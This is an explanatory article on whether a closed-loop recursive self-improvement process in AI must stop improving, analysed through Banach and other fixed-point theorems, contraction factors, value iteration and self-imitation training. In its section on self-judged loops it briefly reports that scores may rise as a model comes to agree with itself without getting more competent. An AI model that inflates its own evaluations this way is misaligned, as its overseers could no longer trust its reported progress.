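# Can self-improvement without outside information go on without limit? Fixed-point and contraction arguments

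## What is a self-improvement loop without outside information?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to make a better version of itself, and the better version then does the same. Usually the system also receives outside information, which is anything that bears on the task and does not come from the system itself, such as new data, measurements, human judgements or experimental results. In a closed loop, the system receives no outside information after the process starts. Electricity, chips and time are not information, so a closed loop may have any amount of computing power. Some researchers argue that the system's capability must eventually stop rising in such a loop. Others think that computation alone can raise it much further.

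In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This argument does not specify what the machines learn from. That question became practical when developers began to train language models on text that the models had written. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, treats this as now ordinary engineering practice. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), developers do it partly because expert-written data is scarce and expensive, and partly because a model that has caught up with its human teachers may learn little from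 their corrections.

### The loop as an iteration

A self-improvement loop runs in rounds. The state is everything that one round passes to the next, and the update map is the rule that turns the state before a round into the state after it. With *s*ₜ for the state after *t* rounds and *F* for the update map,

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₜ).

In a closed loop, each new state depends only on the previous one, so the starting state and the map determine the entire history. In a loop that takes in outside information, the new state also depends on whatever arrived in round *t*, so two such loops that start alike can diverge because they receive different information.

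In the simplest case the state is a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In one round, the model might write ten thousand answers, a filter might discard most of them, and a training run might adjust the weights on the rest. The state can also include more than weights. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the computing substrate, the model's parameters, and stored items such as memories, skills, tools and workflows. Each round generates candidate changes, selects one and commits it, without assuming that the change is an improvement. For programs that write software, the important part of the state may be code. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) describes such a system as frozen weights inside a rewritable "scaffold" of tools, tests and prompts, so the state can change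 every round while the model stays the same.

Recursive self-improvement in Good's sense changes the improvement procedure too, and it may look as if no single map could describe a loop of that sort. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, use two equations, which in slightly simplified notation are

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*φ*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *D*ₜ) and *φ*ₜ₊₁ = *R*(*φ*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *D*ₜ).

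The learner *x* consists of the robot's policies, predictive models and skills. The improver *φ* consists of the procedures that choose experience, construct feedback and accept or reject changes. *D* is the experience available in that round. A robot's loop is open because it gets *D* from the physical world. In a closed loop, the system must produce *D* itself from *x* and *φ*. Both equations then depend only on the pair (*x*, *φ*), so the pair can serve as the state and the two equations together as one update map.

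If a system also rewrites *R*, the procedure that revises the improver, then *R* becomes part of the state too. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that a system can store a changing improvement procedure as code and run it with one fixed program, an interpreter, though this takes some extra computation. This guarantees that *F* exists, but not that it is smooth or that small changes to the state have small effects, since changing one character of a program can change everything the program does.

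Chance is a smaller complication, because language models draw words at random and the same state could apparently lead to different successors. On a computer, though, the draws come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, the seed. Sunehag therefore treats a run as deterministic once the seed, the state, the inputs and the arithmetic are fixed. The seed can be included in the state. Alternatively, the state can be a probability distribution over possible models, which *F* turns into another distribution. Truly random draws would not open the loop either, because they carry no information about the task.

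Whether a loop is closed depends on where one draws the line around the system. Suppose a controller program writes prompts for a model, checks the answers and asks again. Sunehag observes that each prompt is an input if the line is drawn around the model alone, but a product of the system's own computation if it is drawn around the whole workflow. Once drawn, the line must stay fixed while the loop runs. An encyclopedia on the system's disk at the start is part of *s*₀, but a web page the system fetches in round 50 is outside information.

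The literature often uses a looser definition. Yang and colleagues require only that the process run without continuing human annotation or correction, and they allow teacher models, verifiers and live tools. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. An unstaffed laboratory that ran its own experiments would meet that definition, even though the experiments would supply the outside information that the fixed-point argument excludes. In nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues survey, people still audit the results, so a loop with no outside information is more an idealisation than a description of what developers run.

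### Distributions, training and distances

The arguments about such loops borrow a small stock of ideas from machine learning and mathematics.

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

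If "the" has a 10 per cent chance of opening a text and "cat" has a 5 per cent chance of coming next, 0.5 per cent of the model's texts begin with "the cat". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a model generates text by drawing a token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and drawing again.

Fine-tuning means training a model further, after its main training, on some set of texts, which makes the model more likely to produce texts of that kind. The texts can be samples from the model itself. If a model generates 1,000 stories and 700 of them end happily, a successor trained on those stories will end roughly 70 per cent of its own happily.

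Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of texts to imitate. The model makes an attempt, the attempt is scored, and training raises the probability of attempts that scored well. For example, if the model is asked for 17 × 24, it gets a score of 1 for answering 408 and 0 for anything else. The model's current behaviour determines which attempts it makes, and therefore what it can learn from next.

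Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities *p*(*x*), it equals −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. A model's entropy likewise falls to 0 if it comes to write the same story every time.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how poorly one distribution, *q*, predicts data that come from another, *p*:

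*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ (*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)).

The divergence is zero when the forecaster's probabilities match the real coin's. If the real coin is fair and the forecaster believes one side comes up nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.74 bits per toss. If the real coin is the biased one and the forecaster believes it is fair, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. The divergence is therefore not a mathematical distance, which must be the same in both directions. A distance must also be zero only between identical things, and going through a third point must never be shorter than going directly.

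Whether a loop brings states closer together depends on how we measure the distance between them. One option is to compare weights, so that two toy models with weights (1, 2) and (4, 6) are 5 apart by Pythagoras' theorem. Another is to compare the models' distributions over outputs. These distances can differ greatly, because swapping two of a neural network's internal units along with their connections can change its weights a lot but leaves its behaviour identical.

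Wasserstein distance is a common way to measure how far apart two distributions are. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. A model that always answers 3 is at distance 2 from a model that always answers 5, and at distance 47 from one that always answers 50. Total variation, a cruder measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any one event. Both pairs are at total variation distance 1, because the two models in each pair never give the same answer.

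A fixed point is a state that the update map leaves unchanged, so that *F*(*s*) = *s*. The map that halves a number and adds 1 has the fixed point 2, and a loop that starts from 10 approaches it through 6, 4, 3 and 2.5. The Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest factor by which the map can multiply the distance between two inputs. For the halving map it is ½, so the starting points 10 and 4, which are 6 apart, become 6 and 3 after one round, which are 3 apart. A loop does not always approach a fixed point of its map. Doubling leaves 0 unchanged, but its Lipschitz constant is 2, and a loop that starts from any other number moves farther from 0 each round.

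### What selects the training data

Closed loops differ most in what decides which of the model's outputs go into the next round of training.

In self-imitation, the successor learns to reproduce its predecessor's unfiltered outputs, both good and bad, as with the thousand stories above.

In a self-judged loop, the model scores or selects its own outputs and trains on the result. For example, it might write eight solutions to a problem, rate them, and learn from the one it rated highest. The model uses the same weights to write and to judge, so each round of training can change how it does both. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, warn that the score in such a loop may rise because the model increasingly agrees with itself, without any gain in competence.

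In a rule-judged loop, a fixed rule scores the model's outputs and stays the same as the model changes. For example, a chess program plays against itself and the rules of chess determine who won, or a theorem prover writes candidate proofs and a proof checker, a program that verifies every step, accepts or rejects them. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness, and call learned or prompted evaluators without one "judges". A frozen reward model, a network that earlier learned to predict which answers people prefer, is a borderline case. It stays the same throughout the loop, as a rule does, but a high score from it does not guarantee a good answer.

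Researchers disagree about whether a loop judged by rules is closed. Zenil and colleagues say it is not closed "in the relevant sense", because the rules of Go and the verdicts of a proof checker do not depend on the model's current beliefs and so give the system a check outside itself. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a design for self-improving systems, likewise requires the part that judges changes to be fixed and external to the process that proposes them. Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind counts such a loop as closed. The closed system in his *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) has no inputs or outputs and contains a model, a list of conjectures and the proof checker Lean.

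The two camps agree about what happens in such a loop but define "closed" differently. Zenil and colleagues call a loop closed if nothing independent of the model can correct it, while Schaul calls it closed if nothing new comes in. The fixed-point argument concerns what comes in, so in what follows the rule counts as part of the starting system, and a rule-judged loop counts as closed. A proof checker, for example, gives the same verdict on the same proof in every round, and anyone with a copy of *s*₀ and enough computing power could work out all its verdicts in advance. It adds no new observations, so *s*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₜ) still holds, with the rule built into *F*.

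Under this convention, whether a program's running time counts as outside information depends on how the loop measures it. Zenil and colleagues list running time among the independent tests that a self-improving system can use. A loop that counts the program's steps in a fixed simulator remains closed. But timing the program on a physical machine brings in outside information, because the result depends on heat, memory chips and other facts about the world that were not in *s*₀.

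### State and capability

Each round of the loop passes a state to the next, and capability is a score given to that state. If *C* is the scoring function, capability after *t* rounds is *C*(*s*ₜ). Schaul has an observer outside the system do the scoring, and the scores never feed back into the system. This keeps capability separate from the signal that selects training data within the loop. In Schaul's mathematical example, the model earns a point for each new verified proof of a statement on its list, while the observer checks only whether the system has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was open in 2024. The model could therefore earn points for years without raising the observer's score.

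Some models of self-improvement treat capability as the state. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) represents it as a single number whose rate of growth depends on its current value, on policy and on the supply of computation, data, energy and capital. This makes the model easier to analyse, but it assumes that two systems with equal scores and equal resources will improve in the same way. Two theorem provers might each solve 70 per cent of a test, but if one has a large store of reusable lemmas and the other has none, there is little reason to expect them to improve equally in the next round.

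Han and colleagues want separate evidence that a system has changed, that it has become more capable, and that it has become better at making improvements, since none of these guarantees the next. To show that a revised improvement procedure is better, they would start the old and new procedures from the same learner, give both the same resources, and compare the results.

Three descriptions of a loop's scores over time are also easy to confuse. A loop keeps improving if each round scores higher than the last. It converges if its scores close in on a particular number and stay near it. It grows without limit if its scores eventually pass any given number for good. The scores ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on keep improving and converge to 1, which they never reach. A loop that starts at 0 and gains 1 in its first round, ½ in its second, ⅓ in its third and so on grows without limit, even though its gains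 also shrink towards zero. It needs more than 12,000 rounds to pass 10. Shrinking gains therefore do not prove that a loop has a ceiling. A score that levels off does not prove it either if the scale has a maximum, as a percentage does.

A fixed evaluator does not by itself make a self-improvement loop converge. A proof checker that never changes can keep accepting proofs of new theorems indefinitely, and whether the number of proved theorems levels off depends on the rest of the loop. Published definitions do not always distinguish the two properties. Chen and colleagues define "bounded self-refinement" as improvement against a fixed external evaluator and describe it as convergent, in contrast to open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria.

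If the states converge to some *s*\* and the capability score *C* is continuous there, capability converges to *C*(*s*\*) and so cannot grow without limit. But capability can converge even when the state does not. For example, if a network's internal units swap places every round, its weights keep changing while its score stays the same.

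## What does the fixed-point argument claim, and what does the contraction theorem prove?

A continuous capability score converges whenever the states do, so the fixed-point argument needs a reason for the states to converge. Its most precise version relies on contraction, which means that each round brings any two possible states closer together by at least a fixed factor. Written out in full, that version has four premises:

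1. The same update map *F* acts in every round.
2. *F* takes every state in some complete space to a state in the same space.
3. *F* is a contraction on that space. For some number *q* below 1, the contraction factor, *d*(*F*(*s*), *F*(*s*′)) ≤ *q* × *d*(*s*, *s*′) for every pair of states, where *d* is the distance between them.
4. The capability score *C* is continuous, so small enough changes in the state make only small changes in capability.

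The conclusion is that the states converge to a single fixed point *s*\* from any starting state, and capability converges to *C*(*s*\*).

A closed loop satisfies the first premise if the state includes everything that changes between rounds, such as a rewritten training procedure. The second premise, that the space is complete, is mostly a technicality. A space is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point in the space. Lists of real numbers, such as a network's weights, form a complete space. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Pranjal Rawat, 2026) gives an example of a contraction that has no fixed point because its space is incomplete. Halving is a contraction on the numbers above 0 and up to 1, but the sequence ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on converges to 0, which is not in the space.

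The contraction premise is much harder to justify, and it does not follow from the absence of outside information. For example, a loop that doubles a number every round uses no outside information, but it also doubles the distance between any two starting numbers.

### Banach's theorem

Convergence follows from these premises by a theorem Stefan Banach published in 1922. A contraction from a complete space to itself has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly from any starting point converges to it.

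The proof, which Rawat gives in full, adds up the lengths of the steps. Let *D* be the distance between *s*₀ and *s*₁. Since *F* takes *s*₀ to *s*₁ and *s*₁ to *s*₂, the second step is at most *qD* long. The third is at most *q*²*D*, and so on. All the steps after round *t* together therefore cover at most

*q*ᵗ*D* + *q*ᵗ⁺¹*D* + *q*ᵗ⁺²*D* + … = *q*ᵗ*D* / (1 − *q*).

This total shrinks to zero as *t* grows, so the states get arbitrarily close to one another, and completeness gives them a limit *s*\*. A contraction is continuous, so *F*(*s*\*) is the limit of the same sequence shifted by one round. That limit is also *s*\*, so *F*(*s*\*) = *s*\*. *F* cannot have two fixed points, because it would have to leave the distance between them unchanged and also multiply it by at most *q*.

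Two runs of the map that halves a number and adds 1, whose contraction factor is ½, go as follows.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run from 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Run from 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Distance between the runs | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

One run falls towards the fixed point, 2, and the other rises towards it. If a self-improvement loop were a contraction on the space of all models of a certain size, it would do more than put a ceiling on improvement. A strong model and an untrained one would end up in the same state, and the strong one would get worse if it started above the fixed point. This can be tested by running the same loop on two starting models. If they settle at different levels of capability, the loop is not a contraction on any space that contains both, though it might still contract in a small region around each endpoint.

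The sum in the proof also shows that after *t* rounds, the distance to the fixed point is at most *q*ᵗ/(1 − *q*) times the length of the first step. *Self-conditioned Flow Map Language Models via Fixed-point Flows*, a 2026 paper on text generation, uses the bound in this form. In the run from 10, the first step has length 4, so the bound after four rounds is (1/16) × 4 / ½ = 0.5, which is exactly the distance from 2.5 to 2. Anyone who knew the contraction factor of a training loop could therefore tell after one round roughly where the loop would end.

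Real training rounds are inexact, since each uses a finite sample of data and stops before the fit is perfect. Suppose each round misses the exact result by at most *η*. If *e*ₜ is the distance from the fixed point after *t* rounds, then *e*ₜ₊₁ ≤ *q* *e*ₜ + *η*. Repeating this gives the bound in *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026):

*e*ₜ ≤ *q*ᵗ*e*₀ + *η*(1 − *q*ᵗ)/(1 − *q*),

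which tends to *η*/(1 − *q*). If the halving loop lands 0.1 too high every round, it settles at 2.2 instead of 2, and 0.1/(1 − ½) is indeed 0.2. With a contraction factor of 0.99, the same small error could move the endpoint by 10.

The same calculation applies if the errors come from new outside data. If each round's data shift the result by at most *η*, the loop still ends up within about *η*/(1 − *q*) of the old fixed point. The ceiling here comes from contraction, and closing the loop only determines where it is. A loop that receives outside information can therefore have a ceiling too, if it contracts and the information moves it only a limited amount each round.

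### Why the factor must stay below 1 by a fixed margin

A map that always brings points closer together need not have a fixed point. One example is the map that takes *x* to *x* + 1/*x*, on the numbers from 1 upwards. For two different numbers *x* and *y* in this range, the new distance equals the old one multiplied by 1 − 1/(*xy*), which is always below 1. The space is complete and the map keeps every point within it, but no point is fixed, because 1/*x* is never zero.

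A run from 1 goes through 2, 2.5, 2.9 and about 3.24. Squaring the update shows how fast it grows:

*x*ₜ₊₁² = *x*ₜ² + 2 + 1/*x*ₜ².

The square of *x*ₜ gains slightly more than 2 each round, so *x*ₜ grows like √(2*t*). It is about 10 after 50 rounds and about 100 after 5,000, and it eventually passes every number. Banach's theorem does not apply because the factor 1 − 1/(*xy*) gets arbitrarily close to 1 when *x* and *y* are large, so no single *q* below 1 works for every pair.

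*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) lists conditions under which a weaker form of contraction is enough. On a compact space, which for lists of numbers means one that is bounded and includes its boundary, a map that always brings points closer together has a unique fixed point. A theorem of Boyd and Wong lets the factor approach 1 as the two points approach each other, provided the bound on the factor depends only on the distance between them. The theorem doesn't cover *x* + 1/*x*, because there the bound also depends on where the points are. An AI system would behave like *x* + 1/*x* if its improvements became harder to find as it advanced but never ran out, and if its state, perhaps a growing library of programs, could become arbitrarily large.

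Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argued that with diminishing returns, a system might improve itself infinitely many times and its total improvement could still be bounded. In Walsh's example, each generation improves by half as much as the last, and the system never more than doubles its intelligence. This holds if the first gain is half the starting level, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If the first gain equalled the starting level, the total would approach three times that level.

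Walsh's assumption is weaker than contraction because it compares successive gains within one run, not runs with different starting points. It still gives a ceiling, since gains that shrink by a fixed factor have a finite sum. However, it lacks a reason for the factor to stay fixed. Walsh observes that AI systems have typically improved quickly at first and then met great difficulty, but this only supports the general claim that gains shrink, not theIDEA that they halve each time.

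Yampolskiy (2017) replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* by pointing to the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, whose sum is infinite. The ratio of each gain to the one before rises from ½ to ⅔ to ¾ and approaches 1, so here too no fixed margin separates the ratios from 1. Yampolskiy added that returns might not diminish at all, because an improving system could also get better at finding improvements.

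A few rounds of measurements cannot easily show whether self-improvement has a limit. Suppose a gain of 1/10 is followed by a gain of 1/11. The later gains will add up to about 0.9 if the ratio between successive gains stays the same, but their sum will grow without limit if the gains follow the harmonic series. *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), a blog post that also treats self-improvement as a fixed-point iteration, predicts an explosion if the gains do not shrink and a plateau if they shrink fast enough for their sum to converge. The harmonic series fits neither case, though its sum grows so slowly that it would look like a plateau for a very long time.

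Gains can also shrink because the quality score has a maximum. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that gains must tend to zero when quality is scored between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that the result has no content without such a bound. The result would also hold for a system with plenty of outside information.

### The choice of distance

The theorem works with any distance that makes the space complete, so whoever applies it has many distances to choose from. *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness* (2017) discusses a result by Czesław Bessaga about this choice. If a map has exactly one fixed point, and so does the map that applies it any number of times in a row, then for any factor between 0 and 1 there is a distance under which the space is complete and the map is a contraction with that factor.

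Even doubling meets Bessaga's condition, since 0 is the only number it leaves unchanged, however many times it is repeated. To construct a suitable distance, we can label each nonzero number *x* with 1/*x*, label 0 with 0, and define the distance between two numbers as the difference between their labels. Doubling a number halves its label, so doubling is a contraction with factor ½ under this distance. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, … then converges to 0 because its labels shrink towards 0. A million, for example, is a millionth away from 0.

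The sequence still grows without limit in the ordinary sense. If capability is the number itself, it is not continuous under the new distance, since a state very close to 0 can have an enormous capability. The contraction and continuity premises must therefore hold for the same distance. Proving that a training loop contracts under some distance does not show that capability is limited unless models that are close under that distance also have similar capabilities.

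The 2017 paper proves a converse, that a map is a contraction under some distance with the same convergent sequences as the original distance if it converges to a unique fixed point from every starting point, and uniformly near that point. So assuming that a self-improvement loop contracts, without specifying the distance, is close to assuming that it converges. The argument is stronger only when someone chooses a distance in advance and proves from how the training works that the contraction factor is below 1.

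A loop can converge even if it is not a contraction. *On Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Fixed Point Convergence* (2026) emphasises that the usual generalisations of Banach's theorem give sufficient conditions for convergence but not necessary ones. For example, squaring takes 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.64 and 0.81, which are farther apart, but repeated squaring still converges to 0 from any starting number between 0 and 0.9.

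### Fixed points that a loop may never reach

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does not require the map to be a contraction. As *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) states it, every continuous map from a nonempty, convex and compact set in Euclidean space to itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If training kept every weight of a network between −1 and 1 inclusive, the possible weights would form such a set, and any continuous update map that kept them in that range would have a fixed point.

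The loop might never reach a fixed point. On the numbers from 0 to 1, the map that takes *x* to 1 − *x* leaves only ½ unchanged, and a run from 0.2 alternates between 0.8 and 0.2. There may also be several fixed points. Squaring these numbers leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged, and a run that starts anywhere below 1 converges to 0. *Metagoals* points out that Brouwer's theorem therefore gives no general method for finding a fixed point, whereas applying a contraction repeatedly leads to its fixed point.

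Brouwer's conditions imply a limit on capability, but that limit doesn't depend on the fixed point. A continuous score on a compact set has a maximum, so capability is bounded whether the loop converges, cycles or does neither. The limit comes from the bound on the weights and would be the same however much outside information the loop received. It could also be far above any capability the loop reaches.

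Another kind of fixed point needs no notion of distance. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) models reasoning as an operation that only adds to a body of knowledge. By a theorem of Tarski and Kleene, repeated reasoning then approaches a smallest fixed point, which contains everything that the available reasoning can derive from the initial knowledge "and nothing more". This fixed point can be an infinite set, so a system can stay inside it and still add knowledge without limit. For example, the axioms of arithmetic have infinitely many consequences, and a system could go on proving new ones forever.

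### How good is the fixed point?

Banach's theorem guarantees that a contracting loop has an endpoint, but not that the endpoint is good. In one standard algorithm, the endpoint is the best possible one.

Value iteration is a method for finding the best way to act when the rules of the environment are known. The value of a situation is the total reward that the best choices would bring from there on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor below one for every step it is delayed. The method starts with a guess at the values, then repeatedly updates them all. Each new value is the highest that any available action gives when its immediate reward is added to the discounted expected value of the next situation.

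Rawat works through an example of a machine that is either good or worn. A good machine earns 1 if kept, and half the time it becomes worn. A worn machine earns 0.2 if kept and stays worn. Replacing a machine costs 0.5 and always gives a good one. The discount factor is 0.9.

The first round starts from a guess of 0 for both states and gives a value of 1 for a good machine and 0.2 for a worn one, because keeping the machine is the better choice in each case. In the second round, keeping a good machine is worth 1 + 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2) = 1.54. Keeping a worn machine is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38, but replacing it is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, so replacing it is now the better choice. The values continue as follows.

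| Round | Good machine | Worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.873 | 0.886 |
| 4 | 2.242 | 1.186 |
| Fixed point | 5.345 | 4.310 |

The discount makes the update a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most 1 in each state, their forecasts of what follows also differ by at most 1, and the discount reduces this to at most 0.9. Picking the better of two actions cannot widen the gap. The contraction factor is therefore 0.9, where the distance between two guesses is the larger of their differences in the two states.

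Value iteration receives no outside information once it has the rewards and probabilities, so it is a closed loop. Its fixed point gives the true values under the best possible policy, which here is to keep a good machine and replace a worn one. The loop stops improving only because no better policy exists. It has the best policy from the second round onwards, but its values take 59 rounds to come within 0.01 of the fixed point, or 847 if the discount factor is 0.99.

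A small change to the update rule gives a worse endpoint at the same speed. If the update includes only the option of keeping the machine, the contraction factor is still 0.9, but the values converge to about 3.45 and 2, well below what a better policy would earn. The contraction factor doesn't reflect this difference because it measures how quickly a loop settles, not where it settles.

A loop can also settle on mistakes. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked three small language models to review and improve their own previous answers up to ten times. The amount of text that changed between versions fell by about 55 per cent between the early and late rounds, but wrong answers often remained in tidier wording. DeVilling explains this with an informal version of the fixed-point argument: without new evidence, each step applies almost the same function to almost the same text, so the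 answer converges on something fluent that may be no more correct than the first attempt. Ten rounds are too few to show whether the changes would have shrunk by a fixed factor, and the models' weights never changed, so the experiment tested revision, not training.

### Who makes the argument

Some work applies the contraction theorem to a self-improving AI's goals without arguing for a ceiling on its capability. In a 2013 blog post, *Quasi-Mathematical Speculations on Contraction Maps and Hypothetical Friendly Super-AIs*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered a chain of systems that each build the next. If the goals of successive systems contract, the goals converge, and the builders can hope that later systems will respect them. Goertzel still expected each system to be more intelligent than the last. Contraction of the goals puts no limit on capability if capability depends on other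 parts of the system's state. Goertzel called the idea speculative and conceded that the contraction property might not hold. *Metagoals* develops a similar idea and treats contraction as a property to design into a system to keep its goals stable.

*Success Can Still Fail* (2026) comes closer to the argument for a ceiling because it applies Banach's theorem to a model that trains repeatedly on its own data. However, its convergence result depends on an assumed Lipschitz bound for the training step.

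Others reach a similar conclusion without Banach's theorem. Zenil and colleagues focus on loops in which a model mainly imitates itself, with no independent check. Based on results of this kind, Chen and colleagues distinguish "recursively self-improving" from "unboundedly self-improving", and argue that internal revision alone justifies only the first description.

*When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data* (2025) models a system that feeds its output back into its own context. It proves, under its assumptions, that the loop has no fixed point and grows without bound after it crosses a threshold. This does not contradict Banach's theorem, because such a loop is not a contraction on a complete space. The outcome of feeding a system its own output therefore depends on what the update does.

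### Does a closed loop have to contract?

A recent paper tries to close the gap between having no outside information and contracting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, study language models that write their own questions and train on their own answers. They measure what they call learnable information gain, which is how much worse a small model fitted to the previous round's data predicts the new round's data. If the small model fits perfectly, and *p*ₜ is the distribution of the data in round *t*, the gain is

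*G*ₜ = *D*(*p*ₜ ‖ *p*ₜ₋₁) + *H*(*p*ₜ) − *H*(*p*ₜ₋₁),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and *H* the entropy. The first term measures how far the data have moved, and the rest measures how much more varied they have become.

Proposition 3 of the paper states that this gain never rises from one round to the next if neither the divergence between successive rounds nor the change in entropy grows. The proof adds the two inequalities. If both quantities also tend to zero, so does the gain. These results are correct, but the conditions already contain nearly everything in the conclusion.

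In a remark after the proof, Wang and colleagues write that a closed loop meets the conditions "because the model trains only on its own outputs". In support, they cite a 2020 result by Mobahi and colleagues that a model repeatedly trained on its own predictions can express an increasingly narrow range of solutions. They also offer a proposition that connects their loop to that result, but it assumes that the gain has already fallen to zero or below, so it cannot explain why the gain falls.

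A simple loop with no outside information can violate the conditions. Suppose the model is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9999. Each round, it generates tosses at temperature 2, a common sampling setting that flattens the probabilities, and its successor learns to match them. With two outcomes, temperature 2 replaces the odds by their square root, so odds of 9,999 to 1 become about 100 to 1, then 10 to 1, then 3.2 to 1. The divergence between rounds grows from about 0.05 bits to 0.18, the change in entropy from about 0.08 bits to 0.36, and the gain from 0.13 bits to 0.54. The gain falls only later, as the coin approaches fairness.

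The proposition does not imply a plateau, even where the conditions hold. For example, a loop could start with a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and swap the probabilities of heads and tails every round. The coin would alternate between two states, with the same divergence each round and no change in entropy. The gain would stay at about 2.5 bits per toss forever, which the proposition allows.

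The gain is also a poor guide to capability. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, and after one more round of training always answers it correctly. The divergence is 1 bit and the entropy falls by 1 bit, so the gain is zero even though the model no longer has to guess. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the gain was near zero shortly before accuracy peaked and then declined, so it may still be a useful warning sign for loops of that type. But this pattern does not follow from the loops being closed.

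An appendix to the same paper gives a result that does follow from closedness. If neither data generation nor training uses any new signal about a target, the model's information about that target cannot increase from one round to the next. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. The result does not require contraction, and it allows the model's state to keep changing indefinitely. It limits capability only to the extent that becoming more capable requires more information in this sense, and a system that proves new theorems from axioms it already has may not need any.

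## What happens when a model trains on its own unselected output?

The simplest closed loop is self-imitation, in which a successor *R* trains on the unfiltered output of a model *Q*. *R* would be an exact copy of *Q* if training were perfect and samples were unlimited. When samples are limited, successive copies drift from the original and gradually lose diversity.

### Perfect imitation

Language models usually learn by minimising log loss, which is the average of −log₂ *R*(*x*) over the training texts *x*. When those texts come from *Q*, the expected loss has two parts, as Zenil and colleagues set out:

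expected loss = *H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q* ‖ *R*).

The successor's loss on a text *x*, −log₂ *R*(*x*), equals −log₂ *Q*(*x*) + log₂ (*Q*(*x*) / *R*(*x*)). Averaged over texts from *Q*, the first term is the entropy of *Q*, which does not depend on the successor, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when *R* = *Q* and positive otherwise. An exact copy of *Q* therefore has the lowest possible average loss.

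Suppose *Q* is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A copy of *Q* has an expected loss of 0.47 bits per toss on *Q*'s output, which is the coin's entropy, and a fair coin has a loss of 1 bit. A successor that always landed heads would have an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to the tails in its training data. If heads is the right answer to some question, that successor would be the most capable of the three, but training on *Q*'s tosses moves a model away from always landing heads.

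If we compare models by their outputs, the update map is the identity, *F*(*Q*) = *Q*, so every model is a fixed point. The distance between any two models stays the same, which means the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the loop does not contract. Each model's capability is still capped at its own starting level.

The result depends on the successor training on an unaltered *Q*. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, fine-tuned six language models on programs the models had written, without running or checking the programs, and the models' coding scores rose substantially. However, they sampled the programs with chosen settings for temperature and truncation, which cuts off unlikely tokens, so each successor learned a modified distribution. For example, sampling at temperature ½ squares the odds, so over three rounds of training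 on such samples, a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time goes to 69, 84 and then 96 per cent. This raises accuracy if heads is the right answer and lowers it otherwise.

### Finite samples

In practice, each round uses a limited number of samples, *N*. In the simplest model of this, the successor gives each item the frequency that it had among the samples. Let *V* be the model's diversity, defined as the probability that two independent draws from it differ. Each draw from the successor copies one of the *N* samples at random. Two draws copy the same sample with probability 1/*N*, and then they are identical. Otherwise they copy two separate draws from the predecessor, which differ with probability *V*. On average, therefore,

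*V*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − 1/*N*) *V*ₜ.

Half the diversity is gone after about 69 rounds with 100 samples per round, or about 693,000 rounds with a million. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, points out that this training process is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model in population genetics of how variants die out by chance in a finite population.

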